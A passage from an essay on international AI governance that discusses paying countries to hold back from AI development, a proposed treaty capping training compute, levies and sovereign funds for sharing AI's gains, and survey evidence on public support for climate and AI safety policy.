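Cheap Chinese models weaken any plan to secure other countries' cooperation by offering them access to American models. Suppose country D would gain $300 million a year from access to American models and $250 million from a free Chinese one. If the United States withheld access unless D spent $100 million on safeguards that mainly protect other countries, D would lose only $50 million by refusing, which is less than the safeguards would cost. If China set the same condition on its own models, D would lose $300 million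 by refusing, but China would struggle to withhold a model that anyone can download.

### Paying others to hold back

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three motives for benefit-sharing: helping poorer economies grow, letting countries shape their own technology, and serving the giver's diplomatic aims. Payment for restraint falls under the third motive, because the giver expects something in return.

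A giver can share the means of building AI (such as chips, data and trained people), access to finished systems, or money. A country with AI ambitions probably wants chips most, but it could use them to join the race. Access through a website or a programming interface is safer because the provider can watch for misuse and cut users off. Money carries the least technical risk, although a parliament has to vote for it every year. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use benefits to pressure weaker ones, and that some benefits would have spread through ordinary trade anyway. A country has little reason to change its policy in return for a service it could soon buy.

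Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) develops the idea into a bargain among states. Its name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share the benefits of AI with countries that accept the same duties, to compensate them for the burdens of regulation. This treats restraint as a cost like any other, so in the case of D, A and B would have to pay at least the $100 million.

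Compensation may not be enough for a country that could build frontier AI itself. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits, such as cheap medicines from AI research, from sharing power, such as a vote on whether to release the next American model. Only sharing power changes the balance of power much. If the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced systems, China might reasonably fear that it would receive some benefits but no longer be able to resist its rival. The paper concludes that the United States might have to give up some control, which it would find much harder than giving up money.

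The most demanding proposal is a treaty to stop the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition against building AI far more capable than people until somebody knows how to do it safely, which could take decades. The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require permission for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power together than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

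Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty to pause AI development would deprive the world of useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the United States' lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. They accept these harms because they think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries paused. Other countries therefore have to join, so the treaty offers them security and access to AI infrastructure, and threatens those that refuse with economic sanctions.

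The same rule would affect countries differently. A country like D would lose almost nothing in the first year, because nobody there trains large models, though it would wait longer for the better models that others might have built. France would lose the future of its AI industry. Neither would have a seat at first on the council that governs the treaty, because the United States and China would be its first members. This arrangement may well be the quickest to negotiate, but D and France would be accepting limits that two other governments can change, and access to infrastructure is modest compensation for that.

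### Whether anyone should believe the promise

The party that holds back must do so before most of the benefits arrive, so it has to trust the other party to pay later. Suppose party B would give up $100 billion by stopping a project, and party A promises it $150 billion from future AI profits. If B cares only about the average outcome, it should accept if it thinks the chance that A will pay is at least two thirds. If A pays $60 billion immediately and promises the other $90 billion, a chance of about 44 per cent is enough. The upfront payment exposes A to risk too, because B could keep the $60 billion and restart the project.

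Small steps reduce the risk to both. If they split the bargain into ten rounds, and in each round B gives up $10 billion and then receives $15 billion, B never has more than $10 billion at stake. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends such phases, along with deposits that a defaulter forfeits, outside inspectors and formal treaties. It also notes that all of these may fail, because a country that led in extremely advanced AI might become so rich and secure that no sanction could hurt it. If its partners suspected this in advance, that would be enough for them to refuse the deal. They would most doubt the later payments, which depend on AI's largest profits.

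Past promises give some grounds for doubt. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but did not reach that amount until 2022.

Safety also conflicts with credibility. American officials would prefer to offer access that they can cut off if the recipient misuses it, but that makes the access worth less to the recipient. A country that has closed its own AI programme would do better to ask for things that are hard to take back, such as power stations, trained engineers or shares held in its own name. A deal in which both sides give something every year, and lose something as soon as they stop, seems much more credible than one that trades a permanent sacrifice for a share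 of future wealth.

### Sharing the gains at home and abroad

Proposals to share AI's gains within one country have gone further. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 per cent levy on AI companies, payable in shares. A levy in shares doesn't use up a company's cash, and the public gains if the company becomes far more valuable. Such shares could go into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns. Norway saves its oil money in one for present and future Norwegians. Alaska pays part of the income from its fund to residents, who received $1,000 each in 2025.

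Whoever sets up such a fund has to decide who benefits from it. Suppose AI companies worth $4 trillion give the fund half of their shares, which earn 4 per cent a year, or $80 billion. In the second row of the table, Americans account for 40 per cent of the companies' sales and people in D for 0.02 per cent. All the figures are invented.

| Who shares the $80 billion | Each American gets | D's 20 million people get, in total |
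|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $235 | Nothing |
| Countries, in proportion to sales | $94 | $16 million |
| Everyone in the world equally | $10 | $200 million |

The last row would cover half of the $400 million that D needs for safeguards, but it would leave each American $225 a year worse off than the first. A statist can defend the first row for ordinary profits, because American law, schools and courts helped produce them. The defence is weaker for any profits the companies made by exposing D's people to danger without paying for it.

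A domestic levy can take money from foreigners. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, so a levy that diluted every shareholder would transfer some Norwegian savings to the American public. The levy would also give the government a financial stake in the companies it regulates. If a safety rule cost the companies' shareholders $100 billion, a government that held half the shares would lose $50 billion. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of safety, which may be fair, but their government would have a new reason not to impose the rule.

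Tax reform could spread the gains more widely without a world fund. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan under which the largest and most profitable multinationals would pay some of their tax where their customers are. The plan applied to a quarter of their profit above 10 per cent of revenue. For an AI company with revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion, that would be a quarter of $30 billion, or $7.5 billion. If D accounted for 0.02 per cent of the company's sales, it could tax $1.5 million of this profit and, at a rate of 20 per cent, would collect $300,000. The plan allocates profit by sales, with nothing for the risk people bear, so it does least for countries that are too poor to buy much AI.

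Even this modest reform needed American consent. The treaty to carry it out never took effect, and on his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States. A few weeks later, his government walked out of UN negotiations on a separate tax convention. Politicians can tax AI for the benefit of their own voters by passing a domestic law, but to tax it for everyone's benefit they need the agreement of governments that expect to lose revenue.

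### What citizens say they would support

Politicians may be more reluctant than their voters to share costs. The best evidence concerns climate change, where people also have to pay now for protection that everyone shares. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of hypothetical climate agreements and asked which they preferred. The agreements varied at random in their monthly cost to a household, how countries split the bill, how many countries took part (20, 80 or 160), and the penalties for breaking the rules. Because these features varied independently, Bechtel and Scheve could work out how much each one mattered.

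Higher costs reduced support considerably. At any given cost, people preferred agreements with more members and some penalty for cheating. They also preferred that rich countries pay more than poor ones, or that each country pay according to its current emissions, rather than that only rich countries pay. These results are encouraging for a safety fund with wide membership and a graduated scale, but much less encouraging for one financed entirely by the United States and its allies.

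Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014) that most people's support for action by their own country barely depended on what other countries did, though many wanted to put pressure on countries that failed to act. A preference for wide membership therefore does not prove that people will pay only if others do. If attitudes to AI are similar, voters might accept their country moving first on research or testing. It is harder to infer that they would accept a slowdown, because a rival that kept developing AI could overtake their country, while a rival that keeps polluting does not.

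Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch asked about redistribution directly in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), which draws on surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries and further surveys of 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries. The main proposal was a global carbon price that would fund an equal cash income for everyone on Earth. About three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it, although they were told that a typical person in their country would lose money, about $85 a month in the United States.

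Fabre and his colleagues tested whether people's stated support was sincere. In a list experiment, respondents say only how many policies on a list they support, not which ones. Some respondents get a list that includes the global scheme and others get the same list without it, so the difference between the average counts measures support for the scheme without anyone having to reveal their own view. The result was close to the support people stated openly. Many were also willing to sign a petition that would go to their head of government. Both tests make it less likely that people were just trying to look generous, but respondents did not have to pay $85 in either one.

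Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024). Of those surveyed, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. A politician who makes the same mistake may never propose a scheme that most voters would accept.

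Other polls suggest that people's willingness to pay is limited. In a 2018 American poll by the University of Chicago and the Associated Press, 57 per cent of people said they would pay $1 a month to combat climate change, but only 23 per cent would pay $40. Support can also be lower in binding votes than in polls. In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a climate law that would have raised the cost of petrol and flights, although polls in the preceding weeks had shown a majority in favour.

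### What they say about AI

Most Americans surveyed say they would accept slower progress in AI. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and found that 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, while 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. A campaigning group chooses its questions with a purpose, but Gallup also found that most respondents put safety rules ahead of speed.

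In a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, about three quarters of more than 3,000 Americans agreed that the United States should try to create an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Before answering, they received a briefing with arguments for and against the idea. This made their answers better informed than those in a normal poll, but less typical of voters who have never thought about the subject.

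People have less confidence in the two governments that would have to lead such an effort. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A treaty run by a council of the United States and China would therefore begin with low public trust. The EU, the most trusted of the three, has few frontier developers to restrain.

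None of these AI surveys specified what people would have to give up for safety. "More slowly" might mean waiting six months for a better chatbot, or ten years for a cancer drug that AI would have helped to find. The surveys also had no questions about higher taxes, more expensive services or smaller pensions. The Gallup result is good evidence that Americans put safety ahead of speed in principle, but it is very little evidence of how they would vote on a bill.

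No published study appears to have asked people what they would pay to make AI safer in other countries. The climate surveys are a poor substitute, because most people have felt hot summers but few have seen an AI system do serious harm. If Americans were willing to give 1 per cent of average consumption for AI safety, as most people say they would for a stable climate, each would contribute $560 a year. Their testing centre now receives three cents per person. An experiment like Bechtel and Scheve's could replace that guess with an estimate by varying the monthly cost, which other countries join, and whether the money protects hospitals at home or in D. It could also give some respondents real money and let them keep whatever they did not contribute.
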